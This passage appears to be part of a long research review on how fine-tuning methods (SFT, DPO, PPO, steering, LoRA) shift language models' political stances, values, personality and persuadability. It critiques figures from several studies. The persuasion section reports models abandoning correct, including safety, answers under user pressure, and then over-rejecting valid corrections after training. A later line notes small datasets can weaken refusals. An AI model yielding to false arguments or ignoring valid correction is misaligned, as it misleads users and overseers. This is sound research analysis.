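|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | WildChat | −0.12 | +0.38 | −0.26 |
| Immigration | Alpaca | +0.15 | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| Abortion | WildChat | −0.30 | +0.73 | −0.43 |
| Abortion | Alpaca | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| Climate action | WildChat | −0.03 | +0.25 | −0.21 |
| Climate action | Alpaca | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

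Fine-tuning on WildChat raised the model's neutral share on all 11 topics, by an average of 0.41, compared with an average of 0.02 for Alpaca. On immigration, WildChat also raised the neutral share of the other three models by 0.31 to 0.36, while Alpaca changed it by between −0.07 and +0.05.

The datasets' contents explain much of this. The researchers searched each dataset for examples similar to their test questions and classified their stances. About 62% of the Alpaca examples supported the topic in question. Most of the WildChat examples were neutral (63% in one version of the paper and 72% in another). SFT pushes a model towards taking each stance as often as its training data does, and these models moved in that direction.

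Of 500 "neutral" examples from WildChat, 62% were refusals of some kind and only 38% gave a balanced answer. When asked whether abortion should be completely legal and free, the Llama base model answered that it should be legal for the first three months. After SFT on WildChat, it first disclaimed any personal opinions and then listed arguments for both sides. SFT had thus copied much of ChatGPT's reticence, which is as much a habit of answering as a position on abortion.

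On WildChat, nearly all the stances had a drift time of 0.09, which means that most of the movement took place within the first 9% of training. The answers may have changed long before that, because the researchers saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps, and 0.09 corresponds to the first one. The model had seen 64,000 conversations by then.

### Standard preference data

Bhatia and colleagues continued training these SFT models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using about 61,000 pairs from each. UltraFeedback pairs answers according to ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. HH-RLHF compares two answers on how helpful and harmless they are. The researchers tried three algorithms on each dataset: DPO with β at 0.1, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is the reinforcement learning method of the older recipe, and SimPO. SimPO is a relative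 of DPO that drops the reference model and requires the chosen answer to score higher than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

With UltraFeedback, DPO changed the stances of the WildChat-trained Llama model as follows:

| Topic | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Drift time (support, neutral, oppose) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.06 | 0.28, 0.28, 0.20 |
| Immigration | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 | 0.14, 0.28, 0.28 |
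| Climate action | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.14, 0.28, 0.28 |

The paper describes preference training as causing "minimal to no value drift". That is about right for DPO, although it slightly lowered neutrality on every topic and, on immigration, undid nearly a third of the increase from SFT. The description fits the other algorithms less well. SimPO lowered neutrality on climate by 0.24 and PPO by 0.18, after SFT had raised it by 0.25. SimPO therefore reversed almost all of SFT's effect on that topic, using an off-the-shelf dataset. The paper also describes DPO as causing slightly more change than SimPO and PPO, which the climate figures contradict.

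To find out why the changes were mostly small, the researchers measured the value gap in each dataset. They represented the stance of each answer as three probabilities and took the ordinary straight-line distance between the chosen and the rejected answer:

```
gap = ‖ p_chosen − p_rejected ‖
```

The gap is 0 when the two answers have the same stance profile and √2, about 1.41, when one certainly supports the topic and the other certainly opposes it. If the chosen answer scores (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for support, neutrality and opposition, and the rejected one scores (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the gap is 0.14. In both public datasets, most pairs had a gap close to zero. Their answers often differed in style or tone but expressed the same stance.

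### Pairs that take opposite sides

To test this, Bhatia and colleagues widened the gap and kept the rest of the procedure the same. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the two public datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger Alibaba model, answer each one twice. They used system prompts to instruct it to take a strong position for the value at issue in one answer and against it in the other. They checked 100 pairs by hand and found that the answers followed the instructions. They then trained one set of models with the supporting answer labelled as chosen, and another set with the labels swapped.

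On immigration, after SFT on WildChat, the changes were:

| Model and algorithm | Chosen side | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, DPO | Support | +0.53 | −0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3B, DPO | Oppose | −0.06 | −0.40 | +0.46 |
| Llama 3B, SimPO | Support | +0.15 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3B, SimPO | Oppose | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3B, PPO | Support | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
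| Llama 3B, PPO | Oppose | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| Qwen3 4B, DPO | Support | +0.56 | −0.54 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3 4B, DPO | Oppose | −0.24 | +0.08 | +0.16 |

DPO on 61,000 ordinary preference pairs raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 0.02. With fewer than a sixth as many pairs, each with opposed answers, it raised support by 0.53. Both runs used the same method and starting model, so the difference came from the data.

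According to the appendix, training the model to oppose immigration (second row) raised opposition by 0.46 and lowered support by 0.06. The main text calls this a partial shift, since opposition still did not become the dominant stance. It mislabels the 0.46 as a change in support, which would mean that the training had made the model more supportive.

With opposition chosen, Qwen3-4B behaved as the theory predicts for a side that starts out unlikely. Support for immigration fell by 0.24, while opposition rose by only 0.16 and neutrality by 0.08. In the Llama model, by contrast, neutrality fell whichever side the labels favoured. A plausible reason is that both answers in a synthetic pair take a side, so training on them in either direction also teaches the model to drop its disclaimers. After DPO with support chosen, the Llama model's answer to the abortion question began "As an AI, I support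 the right to" and went on to argue for free access without restrictions.

### How well the paper's explanations hold up

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strongly amplifies a stance the SFT model already holds and only partly instils one it lacks. The immigration figures fit this conclusion, but the full results for the Llama model do not. When the chosen answers were opposing ones, DPO raised opposition to abortion by 0.90 and opposition to the death penalty by 0.81. Averaged over the 11 topics, the chosen side gained 0.49 when it was opposition and 0.42 when it was support. For Qwen3-4B, the averages were 0.23 for opposition and 0.44 for support, which fits the conclusion. Part of the Llama result may come from topics where support was already high and had little room to grow, but a rise of 0.90 is too large to call partial. A low starting probability slows DPO down, but enough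 training can overcome it when every label favours the same side.

The paper attributes the asymmetry to the gradient, which it says is strongest when the SFT model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. This can't be right at the start of training, when every pair has the same weight. The simpler cause is that an unlikely stance remains less common than a likely one after the same shift in log-odds.

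The paper also reports that a smaller β produced less drift under DPO, and attributes this to closer adherence to the reference model. But in the DPO objective, a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference. The paper's PPO test found the usual pattern, with larger drifts at a weaker penalty. For DPO, the appendix plots the share of supporting answers against β on three topics but does not resolve the contradiction. A small β could in principle reduce drift in a short run, because β also multiplies the gradient and a small value therefore shrinks the first steps. However, common optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients and cancel most of this effect. The result does not justify lowering β to keep a model near its starting point.

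PPO barely changed the WildChat models' values, but it changed the Alpaca model's a great deal. When opposing answers were preferred, PPO raised the Alpaca model's opposition to immigration by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO, and its opposition on economic and social policy by 0.54. The researchers attribute PPO's small effects to the penalty that keeps it close to the reference model, but the penalty setting was the same for Alpaca, so the penalty alone cannot explain the WildChat results. A better explanation may be that PPO learns only from answers the model writes itself. The WildChat model hardly ever opposed immigration, so the reward model had almost no opposing answers to reward. The Alpaca model opposed it at least 13% of the time, judging by how far opposition later fell under DPO.

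The appendix reports identical Alpaca drift magnitudes for Llama 3B and Qwen3-4B, to the second decimal place, on every topic and for every algorithm. Two different models would not produce that, so at least one of the tables must be a copying error, and the figures belong to one model at most. Some of DPO's lead over PPO and SimPO on the synthetic data may also reflect larger update steps, because DPO ran at a learning rate of 0.00001, 20 times the rate for the other two.

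### Changing one value with survey ratings

In *Value Drifts*, SFT always comes before DPO and uses different data, so the study can't show which method is stronger. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) applies both methods to the same starting models, with training data built from the same survey statements. It also includes activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it answers, without changing its weights.

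The researchers used 594 first-person statements about the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement and conformity. For SFT, they turned the statements into about 16,000 survey questions that ask for a rating from 1 to 6. They recorded the model's normal ratings, then changed those for one target value to 1 and kept the rest. They trained a separate adapter for each value on these ratings. For DPO, another model wrote an opposing version of each statement. The chosen response was the opposing version for the target value and the original statement for the other nine. The researchers computed the steering vector from the difference in the model's activations on the same pairs of sentences.

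SFT had the intended effect on survey statements outside the training set. Ratings for the target value fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points across the three models, while ratings for the other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

The harder test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One writer had refused to lend a large sum to a struggling friend, having only recently got out of debt. Somebody who cares a lot about security should side with the writer, and somebody who cares little about it should side with the friend. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value at stake and the verdicts that high and low commitment to it would imply. Two people who checked 290 of these labels rated them above 4 out of 5 on average. The researchers then measured how far training had shifted the model's probabilities for three fixed verdicts:

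```
gain = Σ w · (p_trained − p_control)
```

The weight w is 1 for the verdict that fits low commitment, −1 for the verdict that fits high commitment and 0.5 for the remaining one. Moving 5 percentage points of probability from the high-commitment verdict straight to the low-commitment one therefore counts as a gain of 10. Averaged over 2,838 posts on seven values, the gains were:

| Method | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Falcon3 7B |
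|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.50 | 10.58 | 5.08 |
| DPO | 0.29 | −3.59 | 1.13 |
| Steering at attention output | 1.18 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Steering at block output | −0.41 | 0.96 | −0.75 |

SFT clearly outperformed DPO in all three models, and DPO moved Llama in the wrong direction. However, the results varied widely between values. Security, with a gain of 60.66, accounts for more than half of Qwen's 18.50 average. Lowering conformity reduced the models' survey ratings by 1.9 to 3.1 points but had no positive effect on any model's verdicts.

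The comparison also favours SFT, even though both methods used the "same data", because SFT's training task was closer to the test. SFT learned to answer a question with a number, and the Reddit test asks for one of a few fixed answers. DPO learned to prefer one first-person sentence over another, which is not much like giving a verdict. Nie and colleagues report survey ratings only for the SFT models, so it isn't clear whether DPO had lowered the target value even on the survey. The control in the formula is a model trained with SFT on unaltered ratings, which isolates the effect of the changed ratings for SFT, but the paper describes no matching control for DPO. The results show that survey ratings can be surprisingly effective training data, but they are weaker evidence that SFT changes values more than DPO does.

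Another experiment in the paper used SFT throughout and changed only the wording of the statements. About three quarters of the conformity statements used words of restraint, such as "follow", "obey" and "rules". After GPT-4o rewrote them to describe things a person actively does, the gain for conformity rose by 5 to 7 points and became positive in all three models. Rewriting statements about other values in the opposite direction reduced their gains. For universalism in Qwen, the gain fell from 14.55 to −11.76, a bigger difference than the gap between SFT and DPO in that model.

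SFT also changed how the models played MACHIAVELLI, a text-based adventure game in which the model picks actions to complete goals and score points. Lowering the value placed on achievement reduced all three models' scores. Lowering the value placed on power had mixed effects, possibly because the survey statements describe legitimate influence and wealth, whereas the game records power-seeking and harm. Raising a value was harder than lowering it. When the researchers set the target ratings to 6, the verdicts changed less in Llama and Qwen and barely at all in Falcon. All three models had rated most values highly from the start.

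### Personality and emotion

Personality traits lie somewhere between values and tone, and psychologists have several ways of measuring each one. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) tried to raise or lower the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in language models. They compared SFT and DPO, both with LoRA adapters, against steering vectors and plain prompting. They measured the results with three tests: a multiple-choice personality questionnaire, a set of described situations where GPT-4o scored the model's open-ended responses for the trait, and a classifier trained on human essays that estimated the trait from the model's writing style.

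Training a model to be extraverted with SFT or DPO worked well on the questionnaire but poorly on the other two tests, where its handling of situations and its writing style changed much less. Steering a narrow band of middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on situations and style. A prompt with a few examples separated high from low extraversion most clearly in writing style, although it drove nearly all the situational scores to the maximum. The results for the other four traits were similar.

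The training data probably contributed to this pattern, because it consisted of statements that express or deny a trait, much like the items in a personality questionnaire. In Nie and colleagues' models, a change did carry over from survey ratings to judgements about real conflicts. But the models still only had to choose among three labels, and the weakness that Banayeeanzade and colleagues found appears when a model has to write freely. A shift in questionnaire scores after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence of a shift in behaviour.

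In the study's tests of emotions such as anger and joy on Llama 3.1 8B, SFT produced the intended emotion in 73.5% of open-ended texts, DPO in 57.8% and the best prompt in 87.3%. When asked to pick its current emotion from a list, the prompted model chose the intended one every time, the SFT model 46.7% of the time and the DPO model 34.0%. More DPO training changed the result unpredictably and made the text worse. The two training methods can't be ranked from these figures, because SFT and DPO used different datasets and the reported runs differ greatly in length, with an intensity setting of 2,048 for SFT and 128 for DPO. The figures do show that an instruction in the prompt can influence a model's tone more than either kind of training.

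### Method, sequence or data

Across these studies, SFT usually appears to be a stronger influence than preference training. One possible reason is that imitation is a more powerful way to train than comparison. Another is that SFT comes first, when the model has no settled way of answering. The datasets that developers use for SFT may also contain more information about values than those used for preference training.

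Of the three explanations, training data has better evidence than method or position in the training sequence. DPO's effect on support for immigration rose from 0.02 to 0.53 when the two responses in each pair expressed different views, with the method and position unchanged. SFT had little effect on neutrality when the training data was Alpaca. Its stronger effect in *Value Drifts* is largely due to WildChat, which repeats the same reticent manner across many conversations.

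Even so, a developer may not be able to predict a model's values from the SFT data. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing examples with an undesirable trait from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. The model may learn the trait from examples that don't display it.

The effect of a stage's position in the sequence is harder to assess, because Bhatia and colleagues never changed the order of the stages. Their SFT stage trained a base model that gave opinions freely, while their preference stage trained a model that had already learned to avoid giving them. Nie and colleagues removed this difference by starting SFT and DPO from the same model. SFT still had the larger effect, but its training examples took a different form.

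Evidence from much larger models suggests that later stages can leave the effects of SFT mostly intact. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind researchers gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the usual SFT. On a range of safety tests, these models scored much like the production versions, which had also been through the later stages. The result surprised the researchers, who attribute these safety properties to pretraining and SFT together and do not extend the finding to other model families. They leave open whether the later stages couldn't have changed the properties or merely had no data that pushed in another direction. A later stage did change safety-related values in Olmo 3. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that these values rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

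None of these experiments isolates the effect of the training method. A fair test would train two copies of one SFT model on the 9,453 synthetic prompts, one by SFT on the chosen answers alone and the other by DPO on the same chosen answers paired with the rejected ones. Both copies would need the same number of steps and a learning rate tuned separately for each loss. Repeating both runs from the base model would show how much the order of training matters.

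## How much data a change takes

In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, about 9,500 preference pairs with a wide value gap changed a model's stance on immigration far more than 61,000 ordinary pairs did. A dataset's size is therefore a poor guide to its effect. The effect depends a lot on how likely the model already was to behave in the intended way, and on how clearly the examples show that behaviour. Examples built on varied prompts usually achieve more than the same number built on a few prompts. A change also takes more data if it has to hold in every kind of conversation rather than on a single topic.

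### The distance to cover

Log-odds give a rough measure of how much training has to change a model's behaviour. If a model behaves in some way with probability p, the log-odds of that behaviour are ln(p / (1 − p)), and preference training works by shifting them. The table gives the shift required for each of four invented goals.

| Goal | Starting rate | Target rate | Shift in log-odds (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
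| Make a fairly common behaviour the norm | 35% | 90% | 2.8 |
| Make a rare behaviour the norm | 5% | 90% | 5.1 |
| Make a fairly common behaviour rare | 35% | 1% | 4.0 |
| Make an almost absent behaviour the norm | 0.01% | 90% | 11.4 |

Nats don't convert to training pairs at a fixed rate, so these figures only rank the goals. The starting rate also affects the cost of collecting data. A developer who wants 100 examples of a behaviour in the model's own words needs about 2,000 samples if the model produces it 5% of the time, and about a million if it produces it 0.01% of the time. At the lower rate, it is cheaper to have a person or another model write the examples.

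### Two mixtures, two curves

The most detailed curves for DPO come from *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025), a study of how easily users can talk a model out of an answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered multiple-choice questions, some testing professional knowledge and others asking it to pick the one safe response. If the model answered correctly, a simulated user spent three turns arguing for a wrong answer. If it answered wrongly, the user argued for the right one. The arguments ranged from cited evidence to plain repetition.

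The researchers built preference pairs from the model's conversations on half of the questions and kept the other half for testing. The "Resist" mixture rewards the model for rejecting misleading arguments. The "Holistic" mixture contains the same pairs plus others that reward accepting valid corrections. Both include one pair per question that favours the correct answer before any persuasion. The table shows how often the trained models gave up a correct answer (lower is better) and how often they accepted a correction (higher is better).

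| Mixture | Pairs | Questions | Knowledge: gave up correct answer | Knowledge: accepted correction | Safety: gave up correct answer | Safety: accepted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Resist | 5,404 | 236 | 72.1% | 92.3% | 13.6% | 64.8% |
| Resist | 10,764 | 472 | 24.2% | 50.2% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| Resist | 16,124 | 708 | 11.5% | 27.6% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
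| Resist | 21,441 | 943 | 9.5% | 21.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Resist | 25,610 | 1,122 | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Holistic | 10,234 | 236 | 84.3% | 96.5% | 24.6% | 86.4% |
| Holistic | 20,382 | 472 | 80.0% | 94.2% | 18.9% | 80.1% |
| Holistic | 30,530 | 708 | 74.0% | 91.5% | 15.5% | 70.2% |
| Holistic | 40,635 | 943 | 74.5% | 91.0% | 14.9% | 70.7% |
| Holistic | 48,332 | 1,122 | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

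Even within one training run, the number of pairs at which resistance to persuasion levels off depends on the kind of question. With the Resist mixture, the smallest dataset produced 86% of the eventual improvement in holding on to correct safety answers, but only 27% of the improvement on knowledge questions.

At full size, both mixtures contain the same 24,486 pairs that reward resistance, but one also contains 22,722 pairs that reward accepting corrections. Adding these pairs raised the rate at which the model gave up correct answers from 6.6% to 73.5% on knowledge questions, but only from 0.7% to 14.0% on safety questions.

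A likely reason is that the Holistic mixture requires the model to judge whether the user is right. Before any persuasion, the model picked the correct option on only about 37% of the knowledge questions, so it often had no good basis for that judgement. On safety questions it started at 72%, and training raised this to about 89%. A model can satisfy the Resist mixture without judging the user's claim, by never changing its answer. After the largest Resist run, the model accepted only 1.2% of valid corrections on safety questions.

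Tan and colleagues kept the learning rate, β and batch size the same throughout, but each run made one pass over its data. More pairs therefore meant both more questions and more updates to the weights, from about 675 updates in the smallest Resist run to about 3,200 in the largest. Training on the smallest dataset repeatedly, for 3,200 updates in total, would separate the effect of more questions from that of more updates. The pairs are also less varied than one might expect from their number, because a single question supplies up to 42 of them across seven styles of persuasion.

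### One hundred to ten thousand pairs

La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, trained five open models with DPO on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 preference pairs about mathematics or programming. They adapted the training settings to each dataset, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size.

| Setting | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
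|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Pairs per update | 32 | 128 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000009 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 |
| β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Updates in total (approximate) | 10 | 16 | 40 |
| Warm-up updates | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The largest dataset had a hundred times as many pairs as the smallest, but training on it took only about four times as many updates. In each run, at least half of the updates came during warm-up, while the learning rate was still rising to its full value. The model trained on 10,000 pairs also had a higher β, which keeps a model closer to the reference model. Any trend across the three sizes therefore mixes the effects of all of these differences, and a weak result at 10,000 pairs could mean that training was too short.

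The study mainly compared DPO with activation steering. The researchers computed each steering vector from only about 100 pairs. On school mathematics problems, the steered models scored between 2.6% and 20.5% higher than their DPO counterparts in relative terms. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because the researchers searched over data samples, layers and steering strengths to find the best vector but used fixed recipes for the DPO runs.

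Even so, the result shows that a small amount of data can be enough when the model already has the ability. Steering with a single vector computed from 100 pairs raised Llama 8B's score on the mathematics problems from 0.72 to 0.82. Such a vector can't contain much mathematics, so the gain must have come mostly from ability the model already had.

### New prompts and repeated prompts

The cleanest comparison between variety and repetition comes from a Stanford study of a very small model. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. SFT gave 78.7% accuracy with 2,830 examples, 83.9% with 28,300 and 88.7% with 283,000. The number of passes over the data fell from 40 to 15 to 8 as the datasets grew, so these results have the same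 weakness as the ones above.

Two other runs used the same amount of training but different numbers of distinct examples. One made twenty passes over 28,300 examples and the other made two passes over 283,000, so each processed about 566,000 examples, counting repeats, at the same batch size and learning rate. The first reached about 83.9% accuracy and the second 86.8%, so ten times as many distinct examples raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

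The same study also used DPO on a different task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, with Shakespeare's own text as the chosen continuation and the model's as the rejected one. DPO on 97 pairs from sonnets the model had already seen in SFT raised a measure of textual overlap with the original by 0.19 points, and 65 pairs from new sonnets raised it by 0.28. To get more from this small dataset, the researchers then made 325 pairs by giving each of the 65 new sonnets five rejected continuations. This gave no gain, and the best version of the model was the one before DPO began. The researchers blame the narrow set of prompts, which is plausible, but changing only the random seed typically moved the score by 0.28 points, so none of the three results is reliable.

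Feng and Yang also found that DPO alone matched SFT on the question-matching task, with 89.5% accuracy against 89.9%. SFT followed by DPO reached 90.1%. These were single runs, and the closeness has a mathematical explanation. With only two possible labels, let m be the model's score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one. The two losses, with DPO as the paper prints it, without a reference model, are then:

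```
L_SFT = − log σ( m )
L_DPO = − log σ( β m )
```

The losses in the study differ only in the factor β, so similar results are almost guaranteed. When a model writes free text, however, the rejected answer is one of countless alternatives, and the losses differ in more than β. The study is useful evidence about repetition, but not about how much data DPO would need to change a value.

### Quality against quantity

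Thakkar and colleagues had already studied which data are worth using in *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024), which drew on more than 300 experiments with SFT and DPO. They found that more informative data helped and that SFT sometimes beat DPO. Their models, such as LLaMA-1 and Mistral 7B, are now several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. Later work has tried to identify what makes preference data informative.

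Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answers mattered more than that of the rejected ones. On a dataset of 4,603 prompts, DPO with low-quality chosen answers lowered the model's score for following instructions from 74.3 to 66.5, while the best chosen answers lowered it only to 72.3. Collecting more pairs with poor chosen answers would be unlikely to help. Replacing a tenth of the data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model itself raised its AlpacaEval 2 score by about five points when the chosen answers were good and by about two when they were poor. Doubling that share brought no further gain.

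Data selection can also matter more than quantity at a much larger scale. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the pairs in five public preference datasets and kept those with clear prompts and a chosen answer that a separate reward model also preferred. They compared the resulting mixture, UltraMix, with TuluDPO, the strongest of the five, using average scores across 14 benchmarks.

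| Preference data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 0 | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | about 270,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, second version | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix, final version | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final version beat TuluDPO on all eight models tested. The first version was only slightly better than TuluDPO on Llama and was worse on two of the smaller models. Its strict filter selected for quality alone, which removed too many examples of ordinary information-seeking and reasoning. The last 3,000 pairs restored some of these examples and raised the scores by 0.7 and 0.4 points, even though their prompts were only of average quality.

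Djuhera and colleagues also found that in four of the five datasets, the reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the reward model or from pairs that are close to ties. If a quarter of the labels really were reversed at random, then at the start of training the 25 reversed pairs in every 100 would cancel the effect of 25 correct ones, leaving the effect of 50 clean pairs. A developer would need about twice as much data to get the same initial effect as with clean labels.

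A common remedy is to discard pairs whose two answers received similar ratings. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,000 pairs from each of three bands of rating margin. DPO worked best on the pairs with the widest margins and worst on those with the narrowest. The study then used DPO on the wider-margin pairs, followed by SFT on the chosen answers from the 7,387 pairs with the narrowest margins. Compared with ordinary DPO, this raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4%. It lowered the score on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 20.4% to 16.6%, although the abstract describes the improvement as consistent across three benchmarks. Moving more pairs from DPO to SFT, for a total of about 30,700 in the SFT stage, reduced the AlpacaEval win rate to 3.8%, almost exactly its level before any preference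 training.

The margins in that study measure quality, so the advice to drop close pairs doesn't apply to values. Two equally well-written answers on abortion can take opposite sides. Because their ratings would be close, a filter on rating margins would discard exactly the pairs that could teach a model a stance.

The rejected answers also matter, at least for programming. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts, chosen answers and training budget fixed for each model and changed only the source of the rejected answers. They trained Qwen2.5 models first with SFT on about 76,000 correct programs by GPT-4o, then with DPO on about 24,000 further prompts. All rejected programs failed at least one test. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 59.7% of new problems when the rejected programs came from models of its own size, and 63.3% when they came from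 a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Across trained models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, rejected programs from a smaller model gave better results than the trained model's own in all 18 combinations.

The researchers think that a student's own failed programs are often so similar to the correct one that DPO has little to contrast. Two checks support this. Rejected programs that were less likely under the reference model gave better results than likelier ones. Rejected programs paired with the wrong prompts still worked better than gibberish of the same length, so part of the benefit comes from learning what bad code generally looks like.

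This qualifies the view that rejected answers hardly matter. It also seems to conflict with the gains that Pan and colleagues got from adding a model's own answers as rejects. This may be because the tasks differ, and because Cai's students had just learned from correct programs, which would make their errors unusually close to correct. The same method may work less well for changing a value. If a much weaker model writes the rejected side of an argument, the pair differs in fluency as well as stance, and the student may mostly learn fluency.

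### Eliciting, removing and installing

The amount and kind of data needed depend on whether the goal is to elicit, remove or install a behaviour. Eliciting a behaviour means increasing how often a model does something it can already do. Removing one means making it rare, and installing one means getting the model to do something it almost never does unaided.

Elicitation takes the least data. The model's own samples supply examples, the shift in log-odds is small, and, as the steering experiment showed, 100 pairs can be enough to locate the relevant direction inside the network. In the persuasion study, even the smallest Holistic dataset raised accuracy on safety questions before persuasion from 72% to 86%, while accuracy on knowledge questions stayed between 36% and 38% at every size of both mixtures. The test questions were new, so the pairs could not have taught the missing facts, only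 a preference for safe options, which the model could evidently recognise.

Training often removes an unwanted behaviour quickly at first, then more slowly. With the Resist mixture, the first 5,404 pairs lowered the log-odds of giving up a correct safety answer by about 4.6 nats, the next 5,360 by about 2.1, and the last 14,846 by 1.1. DPO causes some of this slowing, because a pair has less weight once the model clearly favours the chosen answer. The remaining failures may also come from unusual questions that the data barely cover. The training settings contribute too, so the figures are specific to this experiment.

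A second difficulty with removal is that the pairs don't fully determine what replaces the unwanted behaviour. The Resist model stopped yielding to bad arguments and, on most questions, to good ones too. Removing a behaviour only where it is unwanted requires examples of when it is appropriate, but adding them can weaken the main effect, as in the Holistic results on knowledge questions.

Installing a new behaviour is the hardest case for DPO, because the model won't generate examples of a behaviour it never shows, and DPO can't directly favour answers missing from its data. SFT is better suited to this first step because it makes its largest updates on unlikely answers. Cai and colleagues also used SFT first, training on the teacher's programs before any preference training.

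A low rate of a behaviour doesn't by itself show whether the behaviour is suppressed or was never learned. Bhatia and colleagues' Llama model rarely opposed abortion after SFT, yet DPO made opposition its usual answer. The model had presumably seen many arguments against abortion in pretraining, and SFT had only made it less likely to give them. DPO was therefore closer to eliciting an existing behaviour than to installing a new one.

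Very small datasets can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, so a small dataset is no guarantee of a small change.

### Estimates and pilot runs

Before collecting any training data, a developer can sample a few hundred answers to measure the starting rate and see which goal in the first table is closest. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt also helps to tell a suppressed ability from a missing one. If the model does it well on request, elicitation is probably enough. Failure is less informative, because training may still work. When Tan and colleagues instructed their model to be cautious, it still abandoned 81% of its correct safety answers, but training on 5,404 pairs reduced that to 14%.

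A draft of about a hundred pairs is enough to estimate the value gap, the share of labels that a second annotator would reverse, and how many prompts are really different. Counting pairs can mislead when answers vary in length, which is one reason to count tokens instead, as with the 3-million-token dataset of ethical advice discussed in a later section. The number of updates can also be calculated in advance by multiplying the number of pairs by the number of passes and dividing by the batch size. A run with only 10 or 20 updates may not be able to show anything.

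The test also has to be large enough to detect the change. With 550 independent questions, a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a one-point change could not be distinguished from sampling noise. Rare behaviours need far more samples. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves less than once in a thousand answers, a tester needs about 3,000 answers with no failures.

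Only training can show how quickly the curve rises, where it levels off and what else changes. A useful pilot would train on datasets of at least three sizes, each containing the smaller ones, with the same number of updates and several random seeds. Adapter capacity can also limit the result, so the pilot should use the same kind of fine-tuning as the final run. One small run can be badly misleading. After training on 5,404 Resist pairs, Llama still accepted 92% of valid corrections on knowledge questions, down from 99%, which looks like a small loss in exchange for firmer answers. It accepted 50% after 10,764 pairs and only 14% after 25,610.

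## Whether low-rank adapters make only local changes

Several of the experiments on values and personality trained LoRA adapters, while Bhatia and colleagues updated every weight. If an adapter changed behaviour only on inputs similar to its training data, a developer could change one habit without affecting the others. The update's low rank guarantees much less than this, although people often expect it to keep the effects local.

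### Three meanings of "local"

Calling an adapter's changes "local" can mean three things. One is that the weight update has low rank, which is true by construction. Another is that the model's activations (the vectors it computes as it reads) all shift along a few directions. Developers usually care about the third, that behaviour changes only on prompts like those in the training data, but this doesn't follow from either of the other two.

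The simplest adapter has rank 1. For a weight matrix W and an input vector x, the layer's output becomes:

```
(W + b aᵀ) x = W x + (a · x) b
```

The adapter always adds the direction b, scaled by a · x. Suppose that after training on immigration questions, a · x is about 2 on such questions. If it is close to 0 on cake recipes, the adapter has almost no effect on recipes. If it is 1.9, the adapter shifts recipes almost as much as immigration questions. The rank is 1 in both cases, and the training loss is the same because the data contain no recipes.

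There is still some reason to expect local effects. A rank-16 update to a 4096 by 4096 matrix has no effect on any input at right angles to 16 particular vectors, and only about 6% of a random input's length would lie in the space those vectors span. But a model's activations aren't random, because texts on unrelated subjects share features such as language and chat format, and an adapter can respond to any of these.

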